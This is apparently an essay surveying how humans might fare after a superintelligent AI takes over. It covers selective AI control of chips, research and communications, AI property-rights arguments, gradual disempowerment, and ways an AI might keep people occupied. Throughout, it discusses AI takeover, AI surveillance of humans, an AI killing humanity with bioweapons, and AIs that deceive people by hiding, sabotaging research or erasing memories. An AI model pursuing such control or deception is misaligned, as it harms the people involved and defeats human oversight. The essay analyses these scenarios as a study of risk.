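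Some conservationists value wilderness because nobody manages it, and an AI might similarly value people because nobody plans their lives. Unlike wasps, people can also say what they want. Greenblatt finds it plausible that an AI would respect the wishes of intelligent beings that already exist, and he says that rewiring someone's brain so that they approve of the AI would count as killing them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, and that an AI's other desires would distort any wish to give people what they want. We can't judge from the reserve comparison how likely an AI is to respect people's wishes, but the comparison does show that an AI could want to preserve people without wanting to leave them alone.

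### What each reason for sparing people would require

An AI that kept people for their work would need to control different things from one that kept them because it enjoyed watching them.

| Why the AI spares people | What it would want to control besides threats | What it could leave alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They do useful work | Their work, health and training | Leisure that doesn't affect the work |
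| It likes certain human traits | Upbringing, culture and perhaps biology | Whatever it has no tastes about |
| Others will pay it to keep people alive | Whatever the buyers care about | Whatever they don't care about |
| It wants people to get what they want | Perhaps the harm people do to one another | Most of their lives |
| They are not worth the trouble of killing | Anything that gets in its way | Everything else, until it finds a use for it |

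A reader of Greenblatt's notes suggested that some buyers might want an untouched copy of humanity held in stasis, which might give the AI a reason to stop people from changing at all. Another reader warned that if weak motives matter, odd ones do too. For example, an AI might put a little value on filling Earth with rewarding work for a personal assistant, which would not require keeping people alive.

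Whatever its reason for sparing people, the AI would want to stop them from building a rival or wrecking the machines it depends on. People would find this part of its control the hardest to avoid, because the AI would want it regardless of what else it values.

### From chips to conversations

Building a rival would take a lot of computing power, and the most advanced chips come from a small number of factories. The AI could close or inspect those factories to block the most direct route to a rival without interfering with most people's lives. It would also have to collect or disable the chips people already owned.

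Controlling chips might not be enough if people kept finding better algorithms. If training a rival took 10²⁷ operations today and new algorithms halved that number every year, it would take about 10²¹ operations after 20 years. A computer doing 10¹³ operations a second could finish that in about three years. The halving couldn't go on forever, but nobody knows where it would stop. The AI would therefore have to restrict research on algorithms or keep reducing the computing power it allowed people to have.

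If the superintelligence limited hardware more strictly, it could restrict ideas less. In a town with nothing more powerful than pocket calculators, people could study any mathematics they liked, including the theory of machine learning. But a hardware limit aimed at one dangerous activity would also prevent many harmless ones, such as using modern scanners in the town's hospital or simulating molecules for chemistry.

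The AI would face a similar choice in protecting the machines it depends on. People can make explosives from fertiliser, so the AI could prevent bombings by controlling what farmers buy. It could instead guard its power lines, bury them or move its most important equipment off Earth. Farmers could then keep their fertiliser, and the AI would need to stop only people who came near the equipment. Soares thought that killing people would be easier than making everything robust against whatever superintelligence they built next, but this matters less if the AI has already made a rival very hard to build.

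People planning an attack or a secret laboratory would need to talk to one another. The AI could cut long-distance communications, but this would also stop people from ordering medicine and phoning their relatives. Or it could let people say almost anything and step in only when it heard a plot. It would then have to listen everywhere, because plotters could meet in any setting it promised not to monitor, such as choir practice. So an AI that interferes less with ordinary life may need to observe more of it, and it would have to be able to act on anything it found.

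With these precautions in place, the AI might have no security reason to interfere with art. A song could call for the destruction of every machine, as Butler's letter to a newspaper did. If people couldn't destroy the machines however much they wanted to, the AI could allow both the song and the letter. A less secure AI would have more reason to censor them.

Family life could mostly continue too. Parents could raise their children as they liked, and the AI might even let them teach their children how to make chips, because the knowledge would be of little use without the equipment. The AI might still care about how many children people had if a growing population needed land or energy that it wanted.

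Local politics would be harder to leave alone. The town could elect its mayor and set its school hours and wheat tax, but it couldn't license a chip factory or close the AI's power line. It also couldn't join with other towns to raise an army that could force either.

Whether selective control is narrow or broad therefore depends on what "control" means. The AI might intervene in very few people's lives. But it would have the power to intervene in anyone's at any time, and its limits on equipment would affect many activities it had no wish to control. For example, a composer might be unable to buy a synthesiser even if the AI never interfered with the composer directly.

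### Whether selective control would stay narrow

An AI that had just taken over might still rely on power stations run by people, which would give it strong reasons to control unions, armies and the press. Once it had its own robots and power supply, a strike or an uprising would threaten it less. Christiano likewise thought that killing people to win a conflict was more plausible for a weak AI than for a very powerful one. On this view, control would be broadest at the start and narrow as the AI's lead grew, and the AI might eventually guard its chip factories and let people do almost anything else.

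An AI might instead begin by leaving people free in the areas that mattered least to it, and take those areas over later. People might willingly hand over some decisions because it made better ones, and later find that they couldn't take them back. The AI might also find uses for things it had ignored, or people's discoveries might make a harmless activity dangerous. And once it had sensors and robots everywhere for security, it could use them for other purposes with little extra effort.

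These two views partly concern different kinds of control. As the AI's lead over humans grew, it would have less reason to control them for security, but its growing industry would need more land, water and energy. It might stop monitoring a town's newspaper and, in the same year, flood the town's valley for a reservoir. Whether people ended up with more freedom would depend on which change affected them more. Even a very faint concern for people might be enough to save the valley if the AI could easily put the reservoir somewhere else.

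### Left alone until it is useful

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), by a writer who posts as Raemon, describes playing Factorio, a computer game in which a traveller crashes on a planet inhabited by insect-like creatures and has to build enough industry to make a rocket home. Raemon tried not to harm the creatures, but needed oil, and the only oil fields in sight were in the middle of one of their colonies. Raemon eventually found oil elsewhere, but the search took a lot of time. Later, creatures living near an iron mine kept attacking, and Raemon was tempted to destroy their small encampment.

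The first colony was safe at first because nobody needed its oil, and later only because the player had scruples. An indifferent player would have treated it the same way until oil became useful, so the creatures could not have learned from those early years which kind of player they had.

Raemon sees a similar pattern in American history. Settlers and the government repeatedly took land from Native Americans and forced them onto worse land. Once the United States controlled land from coast to coast, it gave some back, though not particularly good land. This gives some support to the idea that a power becomes more generous once it is secure, but the United States had already taken what it wanted by then.

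If an AI has never noticed a gardener's plot, the gardener has at best a permitted domain. That domain is less secure than one protected by an AI's lasting aversion to touching gardens, because an indifferent AI would have no reason to leave the plot alone once it found a use for the soil.

People could learn little from a long period of peace about which kind of AI they lived under. Suppose an AI is surrounding the Sun with collectors and doubles their number every year. Seven years before it finishes, the collectors block less than 1 percent of the sunlight, and one year before, they block half. People might have farmed under a normal sky for decades before the dimming became noticeable, and some would probably have concluded that the AI meant to spare them.

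If a superintelligence were indifferent to what humans do, activities that use little it could want, such as singing, would be safer than others. But singers need food and warmth, so an AI that took the farmland would end the singing even if it had no objection to it.

### Comfort without power

Nesov thinks the most likely outcome is that people survive comfortably but never regain power. He gives about a 20 percent chance of extinction, a 2 percent chance that humanity gets a significant part of the universe, and a 1 percent chance that humanity is warped into something people would reject if they thought about it carefully. That leaves about 77 percent for comfortable disempowerment.

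He argues that farm animals suffer because people benefit from using them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to mistreat them for gain. If it decided to keep humanity, it could give people the best lives possible with the matter and energy it set aside for them, because good design would take it almost no effort. But that allotment would be tiny. No human mind could grow to match the AI's, and in the very distant future the allotment would run out.

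All this depends on the AI caring about people at least slightly. Nesov compares this to how people might treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. If people could save it safely and with trivial effort, they probably wouldn't let it die out. He thinks training on human writing, or partly successful attempts at alignment, could give an AI this much concern for people.

Nesov also expects the AI to make humanity harmless. He suggests it could do this without altering people's minds, by denying them direct access to the physical world, for instance by running them on its computers. This would avoid much of the policing described above. If nothing people did inside a simulated world could affect the machines that ran it, the AI wouldn't need to inspect their laboratories or listen to their conversations. Their art, families and politics could go on without intervention.

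The AI would still manage this environment, down to choosing its laws of nature. Nesov replies that people already live under physical laws they can't break, and nobody thinks physics coerces them. The comparison works best if the AI fixes the rules and then leaves them alone, as Yudkowsky proposed for a friendly AI. But unlike ordinary physics, Nesov's AI could change its mind about how much energy people should have, and the people inside would have no way to stop it.

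One reader called the arrangement a fragile balance, because people would die out if the AI valued them a little less and would share power with it if it valued them a little more. The range between these outcomes may be wider than that suggests. If keeping people alive takes a billionth of the AI's resources, and people would need 1 percent to have any real influence, an AI could value people enough to give them any share between those two, a ten-millionfold range, and still produce Nesov's outcome. That doesn't make the outcome likely, because an AI might not care about people at all.

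Another reader pointed out that an impatient AI might use up the living world before saving anyone. Nesov agreed that people's survival depends on the AI deciding to save them early enough. He added that an AI unwilling to use many resources might let everybody die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. He counts this as preserving the future of humanity, but it would not save anyone now alive, so not all of his 77 percent is a chance of personal survival.

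A third reader repeated Yudkowsky's point about Arnault and noted humanity's poor record with indigenous peoples and endangered species. Nesov replied that humanity as a whole is a far more prominent cause to help than any one stranger, and that this time helping would take few resources. The reader also mentioned that Jeff Bezos paid to recover Apollo 11's engines from the ocean floor. Very rich people sometimes rescue things for no profit, but they decide what to rescue and where to keep it. An AI might likewise save a scan of someone's brain and never run it.

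Raemon expects most biological humans to die or die out within 10 to 80 years, even if AIs agreed at first to protect Earth and leave it some sunlight. The main reason is that competition would favour AIs that took more resources. A single dominant AI would not face that competition, but it would have to keep its concern for people through every change it made to itself. If that concern faded, people would have no power to restore it.

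## Whether law, property and competition among AIs would protect a human domain

With many AIs of similar strength, people might not have to rely on any one AI's concern for them. If one AI sent its robot to dig up the gardener's roses, others might stop it for reasons of their own. The gardener's decisions about her plot would stand as long as enough AIs took her side. Her domain would be guaranteed against any single AI, but she would still hold it only with the permission of the AIs as a group. If they ever acted as one, they would be a single superintelligence, and she would again have to rely on its concern for her.

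### The case for a shared law

Robin Hanson, who had objected to Yudkowsky's fading superintelligence, proposed relying on law instead. In *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009), he compares humans living among vastly more capable robots to retirees choosing a country. They have few skills to sell, so they mostly want low prices, people they like, and neighbours who won't rob them. Hanson concludes that the robots' values matter less than whether they keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves. Humanity could then live on its "retirement income" in a comfortable but not central place. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he adds that people should make the distinction between AIs and humans less prominent than others.

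Hanson says little about why strong robots would obey such a law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests a mechanism, describing law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority in secret, and each person they approach has good reason to report them. If the majority succeeded, it would also set a precedent, and the next majority might exclude some of its members. These deterrents don't depend on compassion, so they could work among AIs that don't care about people.

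Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, gives a recent version of the argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He thinks the other 49 states don't seize Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion, mainly because nobody's property would feel safe afterwards. They could change the constitution and would easily win a war. He would let AIs earn wages and own property, so that they had something to lose if the law broke down. People could live off their land and shares, even if they had no useful skills.

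The argument has four premises.

1. There will be many AIs, none of them stronger than the rest combined.
2. They will need property and contract law to deal with one another.
3. The same law will cover people.
4. Breaking it for people would make it less secure for AIs.

### Whether AIs would need the law that protects people

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the whole argument. They think it is hard to predict whether one AI will dominate, and suggest that several AIs might build a joint successor to pursue a combination of their goals. Assadi agrees that an AI able to kill everyone alone would have no practical reason to respect property. He puts the chance of runaway software improvement, which could produce such an AI, at only 5 to 10 percent, because chips and real-world data would be in short supply.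 His estimate now looks low. He last edited his essay in January 2026, before the evidence of faster progress that led Lifland and colleagues to shorten their forecasts.

Even if there are many AIs, they may not need courts. People sign contracts partly because they can't read one another's minds. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs could inspect one another to check for honesty, or redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy. People couldn't join in, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a weakness in an AI built to enforce an agreement. If so, AIs would still have to judge one another partly by past behaviour, so they would have reputations to protect.

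But a good reputation among AIs might not require honesty towards people. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody thinks a man is a thief for taking his hens' eggs. Assadi instead compares AIs and people to Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon is far more sophisticated, but the man's property is safe because both belong to one legal system. People already hold legal title, which hens never did, and AIs that had spent decades working and investing alongside people would have to change the law to exclude them. Assadi's comparison is therefore much more plausible if AIs take over the economy slowly than if they do it in a year or two.

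Daniel Filan challenged Assadi on this in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview. Filan noted that Alaskans do useful work and resemble other Americans, and argued that AIs could agree to rob only those who do nothing useful and still feel safe themselves. Assadi answered that any AI might become useless one day. If newer models replace today's weakest working AIs, those AIs will have to live on their savings, as people would, so they won't want a rule that lets others take the savings of the useless. This reasoning fails if AIs can upgrade themselves indefinitely, though Assadi asks why people couldn't upgrade themselves too.

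Even a very small risk of later losing their own property could deter AIs from seizing what people own. Suppose people own a thousandth of all wealth, and the AIs plan to seize this share and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth would grow by about 0.1 percent. An AI maximising its expected wealth should refuse if the precedent raised its own chance of losing everything by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If people owned only a millionth, an increase of about one in a million would be enough.

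AIs might not fear that robbing people would lead to more looting if they saw people as a special case. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that a sharp line between people and AIs would make it easier to coordinate against people, and would reassure the looters that there was no equally obvious group to rob next. The essay therefore favours a wide range of robots and human-machine mixtures, and opposes separate laws for people and robots.

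Some AIs might also act against their own interests. Filan imagined each AI having a 0.5 percent chance of trying to seize human property. If 200 such AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 63 percent. Once one succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land.

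### How the Cherokee lost their land

In the early 19th century, the Cherokee held land in Georgia and neighbouring states under treaties with the United States. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to adopt modern farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without hardship. Assadi suggests they might have needed only about a tenth of their land. Many Cherokee adopted modern farming, and in 1827 the nation wrote a constitution similar to the American one. They had roughly followed Hanson's recommendation to join the stronger party's economy and share many of its institutions.

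White settlers moved onto Cherokee land anyway, and Georgia declared that its own laws applied there. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia still distributed the land to its citizens by lottery, and President Andrew Jackson did not stop it. In 1835 a small Cherokee faction, without authority from the Cherokee government, signed a treaty giving up the land. Three years later, soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokee and forced them west to what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died.

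Assadi argues that removal was irrational even on selfish grounds, because it taught tribes further west that American promises were worthless, which made negotiation harder and the later wars more costly. So breaking the law did harm the United States, but the fear it caused spread mainly to other Native Americans. White Americans went on buying, selling and mortgaging land, including land taken from the Cherokee, and most had no reason to think they would be next. Race clearly separated them from those at risk, and AIs could be separated from humans just as clearly.

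The case also shows that a legal title is worth little if nobody powerful will enforce it. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* observes that a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company. Economists usually assume that someone will enforce the right, but advanced AI could change whether anyone does.

Assadi also cites conquests in which the losers kept more. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, which made Mexico easier to govern. The Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their land into pasture, until a nobleman pointed out that they could tax the Chinese instead. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. But none of these cases shows what happens to owners whom nobody needs. In Mexico and China, the conquerors spared people because it was useful. Assadi's evidence from Russia doesn't show this either. Industrial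 output fell by about 80 percent after the Bolsheviks confiscated most factories and land, but they had confiscated them from people whose work the economy needed.

### Losing influence without losing property

People could also keep everything they own and still lose their domain. The computer scientist David Duvenaud gave the example of the English aristocracy in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, predicts that all of humanity will lose influence similarly. This could happen even if each AI did what its user asked and none tried to seize power.

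They start from the fact that societies serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Societies also need people to function, which limits how badly a society can treat them. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

| | What it has needed from people | What changes when AI can supply it |
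| --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | Work and spending | Money stops flowing mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to make what people want |
| State | Taxes, soldiers, police and officials | Rulers lose less by ignoring citizens, and AI police won't refuse orders out of sympathy |
| Culture | People to create, adopt and pass on ideas | Ideas can spread among AIs even if they harm people |

Losses in one area of life then speed up losses in the others. Suppose a mill in a small town replaces its workers with AI because a competitor has done so. The workers no longer pay income tax, so the town depends on the mill for most of its revenue. The council fears that the mill will move away, so it drops a rule requiring human managers. The mill also pays for a local news service, written by AI, that praises the change. Voters come to accept the change, other firms automate too, and the council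 needs its residents even less. This can happen even if nobody involved wants people to lose control, because an owner who refused to automate might go bankrupt.

One remedy is to tax the mill and pay every resident an income. Trammell and Ho survey proposals for redistribution in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), and warn that without it, people with few savings could be unable to support themselves. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would make residents depend on a council that no longer depended on them. Duvenaud adds that if a third of the population had no job and could protest all day, governments might feel forced to restrict protest.

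The best present-day evidence comes from rentier states, which rely largely on revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The evidence is mixed, since Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy. But Norway was democratic before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, army and tax office. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. A long halt would leave people with work that only they could do, but progress has been speeding up in 2026.

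Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control less and less of what happens. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more elaborate art than ever but have little influence within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford food.

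### A town with no manager

People could end up living much as they do in the managed town, even if no one planned it. One company's AI might control the river to keep its data centres running. Trading AIs might set prices, and a news service might run whatever holds people's attention. An insurer's AI might forbid workshops from building anything unfamiliar. If any of these AIs acted differently, a more profitable one might replace it.

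No single agent would set and maintain the town's conditions, so this would not be a managed environment. Each AI might control one condition, but none would have standing power over life in the town as a whole. In that respect, the town would resemble the labour market in Peleg's example, where young Israelis' incomes depend on many people's choices.

But people can lose a domain without anyone else gaining it. If all the residents acting together couldn't change the river, the prices or the news, they would not be decisive over any of them, and they would have nobody to petition or overthrow. Still, no single mind would be watching all their plans and adjusting its response, so they might find gaps between the AIs that a single manager would close. If the AIs could agree to close those gaps whenever they liked, they would jointly have standing power and so control the town.

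### How wages can last while their share disappears

Losing influence need not make people poorer. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, including physical work, if they have enough computing power. To keep growing, this economy needs more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, but not more "supplementary" work, such as arts and crafts. As computing power increases, computers eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

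In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

Q is the economy's total computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output that each unit of computing power produces. Workers earn the value of the computing power they save, so total wages are A × H and don't rise with Q. Labour's share of output is H / (Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows.

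For example, suppose there are 10 billion workers and replacing each would take 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is within the range Restrepo cites for a human brain. H is then 10²⁷. Suppose also that the value of A makes total wages $100 trillion a year, or $10,000 per worker.

| Total computing power (operations per second) | Total wages | Income from computing power | Labour's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
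| 10²⁷ | $100 trillion | $100 trillion | 50% |
| 10²⁸ | $100 trillion | $1,000 trillion | 9.1% |
| 10²⁹ | $100 trillion | $10,000 trillion | 1.0% |
| 10³⁰ | $100 trillion | $100,000 trillion | 0.1% |

Each worker earns $10,000 in every row, but a strike by all workers would cut output by half in the first row and by only 0.1 percent in the last. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the world he models, "we would not be missed." He cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, at which point a strike would have no noticeable effect.

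Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, though some workers could lose. The argument is that if a typical group of workers could produce more in a zone without AI, working as they did before, an efficient economy would already have let them move there. But the zone would need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid the workers for both. Restrepo answers that wages and income from land would still rise in total, and that people own the land. That answer fails if people lose their land, as the Cherokee did.

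The result changes if people remain essential for some physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) models an economy where output depends on cognitive work raised to the power 1 − β and physical work raised to the power β. If computers do the cognitive work but only people can do an essential part of the physical work, labour's share of output settles at β. With a β of 0.2, workers would keep 20 percent of output however much computing power grew, and they could still bring the economy to a halt.

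### One person's influence and everyone's

Some people accept most of this forecast but doubt that it would matter much to the average person, who has almost no influence now. If she quits her job, someone similar takes it. Her shopping doesn't change prices, and her vote almost never decides an election. Algorithms she doesn't understand choose much of what she watches. She had no say in whether smartphones were invented, and she has only moderate influence even over her own children's beliefs. Yet she is probably fairly happy, and finds meaning in her family, friends and hobbies. She might not care whether a distant banker or AI decides her economic fortunes, particularly if the AI governs better and brings better medicine. The aristocrats' descendants also lost most of their power, but they no longer die of smallpox, and many are still rich.

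On this view, people could also live extremely well on a tiny share of what AIs will own. A billionth of what Nesov considers reachable would be four galaxies, and if each had 100 billion stars, there would be nearly 50 stars for every person now alive. Rich countries give a share about three million times as large, roughly 0.3 percent of their national income, in foreign aid, mostly to people who can't vote in those countries. AIs might respect existing property because it was the obvious rule to agree on, or treat people kindly to show other AIs that they could be trusted. Some might be curious about the species that created them.

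Competition between AIs might also be milder than many people fear. AIs could copy themselves almost perfectly, so their values would drift less between generations than those of animals or people. The distances between stars would make attacks difficult, and each AI might have resources to spare within its own region.

This could lead to something like Nesov's comfortable disempowerment, but the comparison with today leaves out what people can do together. If a million other voters each toss a coin, one more voter has only about a 1 in 1,250 chance of breaking a tie, yet all the voters together decide the election. A bakery can ignore one customer but not all of them, and an employer who could replace any one striker may have to give in to a whole workforce. The average person lives well today partly because governments and businesses have to respond to millions of people like her, so her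 comfort is poor evidence of how she would live if they could ignore all those people.

AIs might treat people well out of kindness or respect for the law. Whether people would be free is a separate question that depends on whether AIs dominate them. For the good treatment to last, AIs would have to remain generous even as the resources people use became more valuable. Duvenaud imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land, while others come to see this as "criminally decadent" because the same acre could support millions of virtual minds. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that people would lose even their small income, and thinks they might keep it forever.

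The hopeful view also depends on there being many AIs. Even people who expect humanity to do well among many AIs concede that a single AI that took everything would have no rivals to reassure and no law to fear. Humans would then get nothing unless the AI's makers had aligned it.

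## How humans could be kept occupied, and whether that would satisfy them

Duvenaud's family on its acre of land would have all the food and medicine it wanted, but it would still need something to do each day. The argument's fifth premise is that a superintelligence could keep people occupied under its control and that they would not resist effectively. Giving people occupations they would find worth having is harder than just keeping them busy, which could be done by having them count bricks all day. An AI that cared about people would want to give them worthwhile occupations for their sake, and one that didn't care might still prefer contented people because bored people have more reason to make trouble.

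### Sectors, a hidden god and a zoo

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a popular book by a physicist, outlines twelve possible futures. In three of them, humans survive and a superintelligence manages their lives.

In one scenario, an AI ruling as a "benevolent dictator" has ended poverty and disease and divided the Earth into sectors. People can study in one sector, make art in another, and party, play games or follow a strict religion in others. In the traditional sector, they can grow their own food without any risk of famine. At first they may move between sectors whenever they like, and every child learns this at school. Rules that apply everywhere include bans on harming others, making weapons and trying to build a rival superintelligence. Everybody wears a bracelet that can monitor, sedate or kill them. Everyone knows that an AI runs the world, and most people approve.

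Some people in Tegmark's scenario want more children than the AI allows, or more say in how society develops, but they keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. More and more people move to sectors where they can have any experience they ask for, and many come to find life pleasant but meaningless. They can climb rocks or rediscover scientific results, but everyone knows these challenges are "merely entertainment".

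The "protector god" avoids this problem by hiding. It intervenes only in ways that let people still feel in charge of their own destiny, and many people doubt that it exists. In the 1930s such an AI might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It might also plant ideas for useful inventions in people's minds while they sleep. Too many miracles would reveal it, so it lets some preventable suffering happen. People are also limited to technology that they can reinvent with its hints.

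In Tegmark's "zookeeper" scenario, a superintelligence keeps a few people for much the same reason that people keep pandas. It gives them food, safety and enough stimulation to make them interesting to watch. He points out that today's zoos aim to please visitors more than pandas, so he expects these people to live less well than they could.

Tegmark ranks the three AIs using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which has food and safety at the bottom. The zookeeper attends to the lowest levels, the dictator concentrates on education and fun, and the protector god tries to give people meaning and purpose. On this ranking, the protector god does the most for people's sense of purpose, even though it deceives them. That would trouble anyone hoping for an honest superintelligence, but Tegmark assumes it without much argument.

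### Office workers, hobbyists and caretakers

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland and other forecasters published in 2025, the race to build AI continues, and by late 2029 machines do nearly all useful work. Some people act out their old jobs, and others live on a luxurious basic income. Anyone who is unhappy can post angry messages or enjoy extraordinarily exciting entertainment, and most choose the entertainment. In mid-2030, the AI decides that people are in its way and kills them with biological weapons.

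Later in the scenario, the AI fills office-like rooms with bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They read progress reports all day and approve of everything. These creatures illustrate an alternative to keeping surviving humans busy. An AI that wants an enthusiastic audience might find it easier to breed one than to please existing people, in which case its wish for company would not protect them.

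In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an article for Wired, the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted another bleak forecast, in which machines do all the work and the people in charge make sure that everyone has "a wholesome hobby to keep him busy". Anyone who is dissatisfied gets "treatment". Life is so purposeless that engineers have to remove people's need for power or redirect it into a harmless hobby. These people may be happy, but they are not free and have sunk to the status of domestic animals.

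Joy found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned only after reading it that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in this reasoning. The passage describes rule by a small human elite that still controls the machines, not rule by an AI. But Kaczynski's claim that ordinary people would have to be altered before hobbies could satisfy them would apply under either kind of ruler.

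*Living with AGI* (funnyfranco, 2025), a forum essay, describes a future in which humans have real work as an AI's emergency caretakers. The author expects an AI to wipe out humanity and looks for an arrangement in which it might not. The AI keeps a small population who could repair its systems if a solar flare disabled its robots. It keeps them happy by shaping their surroundings and culture, because altering their brains might damage the ability to improvise that makes them useful. After a few generations, they can't imagine living any other way. The author thinks limits on having children would be the weak point, since such limits have often provoked unrest. The AI might grant permission to have children by lottery or for good service, but this could cause envy.

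A. Nobody concedes that the AI could almost certainly build machines to do the same job. Even if it did keep caretakers, most of them would never face an emergency. If a serious enough disaster came once every 500 years on average, someone who served for 40 years would have about an 8 percent chance of seeing one. The rest would spend their careers on drills. Lifeboat crews on a quiet coast also train far more often than they rescue anyone, and few of them would call the training pointless. But they train to save their neighbours, not an AI that confines and feeds them.

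| Picture | Who sets the tasks | Whether people know | Whether they may leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benevolent dictator | People choose among activities the AI designs | Yes | They can change sectors but can't escape the AI's rule |
| Protector god | People, with hidden nudges from the AI | Many doubt that the AI exists | No, and few would think of asking |
| Zookeeper | The AI, for its own interest | Yes | No |
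| *AI 2027* in late 2029 | People repeat their old jobs, and the AI provides entertainment | They know they are obsolete, but most wrongly trust the AI | They can refuse the entertainment but not the AI's power |
| Kaczynski's passage | A human elite | Unclear | No, and the dissatisfied get treatment |
| Caretakers | The AI | They know it provides for them, but know of no alternative | No |

### Filling the day

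If the AI provided food, housing and medicine, many people would lose their main reason for going to work. The AI could then plan activities for each person. At ten cents per million tokens, the price used above for reading speech, a million tokens of planning per person per day would cost about $300 billion a year for everyone alive. A million tokens is about 770,000 words, far more than any teacher or coach writes about a pupil.

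Much of that planning would go into getting the difficulty right. Chess players already do this with ratings, which predict a player's average score from the difference D between her rating and her opponent's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half, so equal players should each score 50 percent. A player rated 100 points above her opponent should score 64 percent, and one rated 400 points above should score 91 percent. An AI could give someone a close game every evening by always finding her an opponent within 100 points of her rating.

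If an AI always matched a player with opponents exactly as good as her, she would keep scoring 50 percent however much she improved. In that respect, this resembles Yudkowsky's hypothetical AI that makes a worker's final wealth the same whatever she earns. But the player's rating would rise as she improved, and she could beat players who used to beat her, so her effort would still have visible results. If the AI played against her itself and secretly made mistakes to keep the score close, her practice would change only how much the AI held back.

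Contests for status would stay interesting even if everything else were plentiful. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that no technology can make everyone come first. He also expects AIs that reproduce to compete for land and energy, so there would always be difficult and important things to strive for. A single dominant superintelligence could prevent that competition, but people could still compete for prizes, office or a good reputation.

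Contests also produce losers. If a town of 3,000 people holds one championship, 2,999 of them don't win it. The town could instead put everyone into divisions of ten players with similar ability. If all ten had an equal chance each season, someone who played for 30 seasons would have about a 96 percent chance of winning her division at least once. That might satisfy people who like to win now and then, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to be the best in the town.

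Research could occupy people for even longer. In Tegmark's knowledge sector, people can ask the AI to lead them close enough to a beautiful result that they can find it themselves. A thousand towns could each discover the same theorem if they didn't share their results. The managed town's chemists could also spend their whole lives working on real problems.

Most of these methods would work without deception. People don't need to believe anything false to eat, play chess against an equal or enjoy solving an old problem. A mathematician who wants to be the first mind to know a theorem is harder to please, because the AI would have to hide that it already knew the theorem or avoid discovering it. It could promise to leave certain problems alone, but she couldn't check that it had kept the promise.

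Deception becomes much more useful to the AI when people want others to depend on their work. A manager whose reports nobody reads may be happy as long as she thinks they guide the company. The AI could make her work necessary instead of lying to her, but then it would have to withhold its own help. Suppose doctors in the town can save 95 of every 100 seriously ill patients, and the AI could save all 100. Leaving medicine to the doctors gives them important work, but five patients in every 100 die who could have been saved. The protector god makes a similar trade-off when it allows preventable suffering. The more important the work is, the more harm the AI does by leaving it to people, so an AI that cared about the patients might leave people only the less important jobs.

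An AI that withholds something from humans may also have to conceal more from them. Tegmark describes another AI, the "gatekeeper", whose only goal is to stop anyone from building a second superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. It might distract researchers who came too close, or erase their memories of what they had found. They would have a research project for life, but the AI would be sabotaging it. Openly banning the research would be more honest, but would leave them with less to do.

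### When leisure has no practical purpose

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that superintelligence goes well and asks what people would live for. He calls the resulting condition "post-instrumental", meaning that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes two stages of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work. Hammerton's (2024) review reports that Bostrom considers this a relatively superficial problem. Bostrom's answer is a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature, games and conversation. Astral Codex Ten's review gives the example of a stereotypical British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog, plays snooker and ends the day with a Jane Austen novel. His life may not be fascinating, but he is probably fairly happy.

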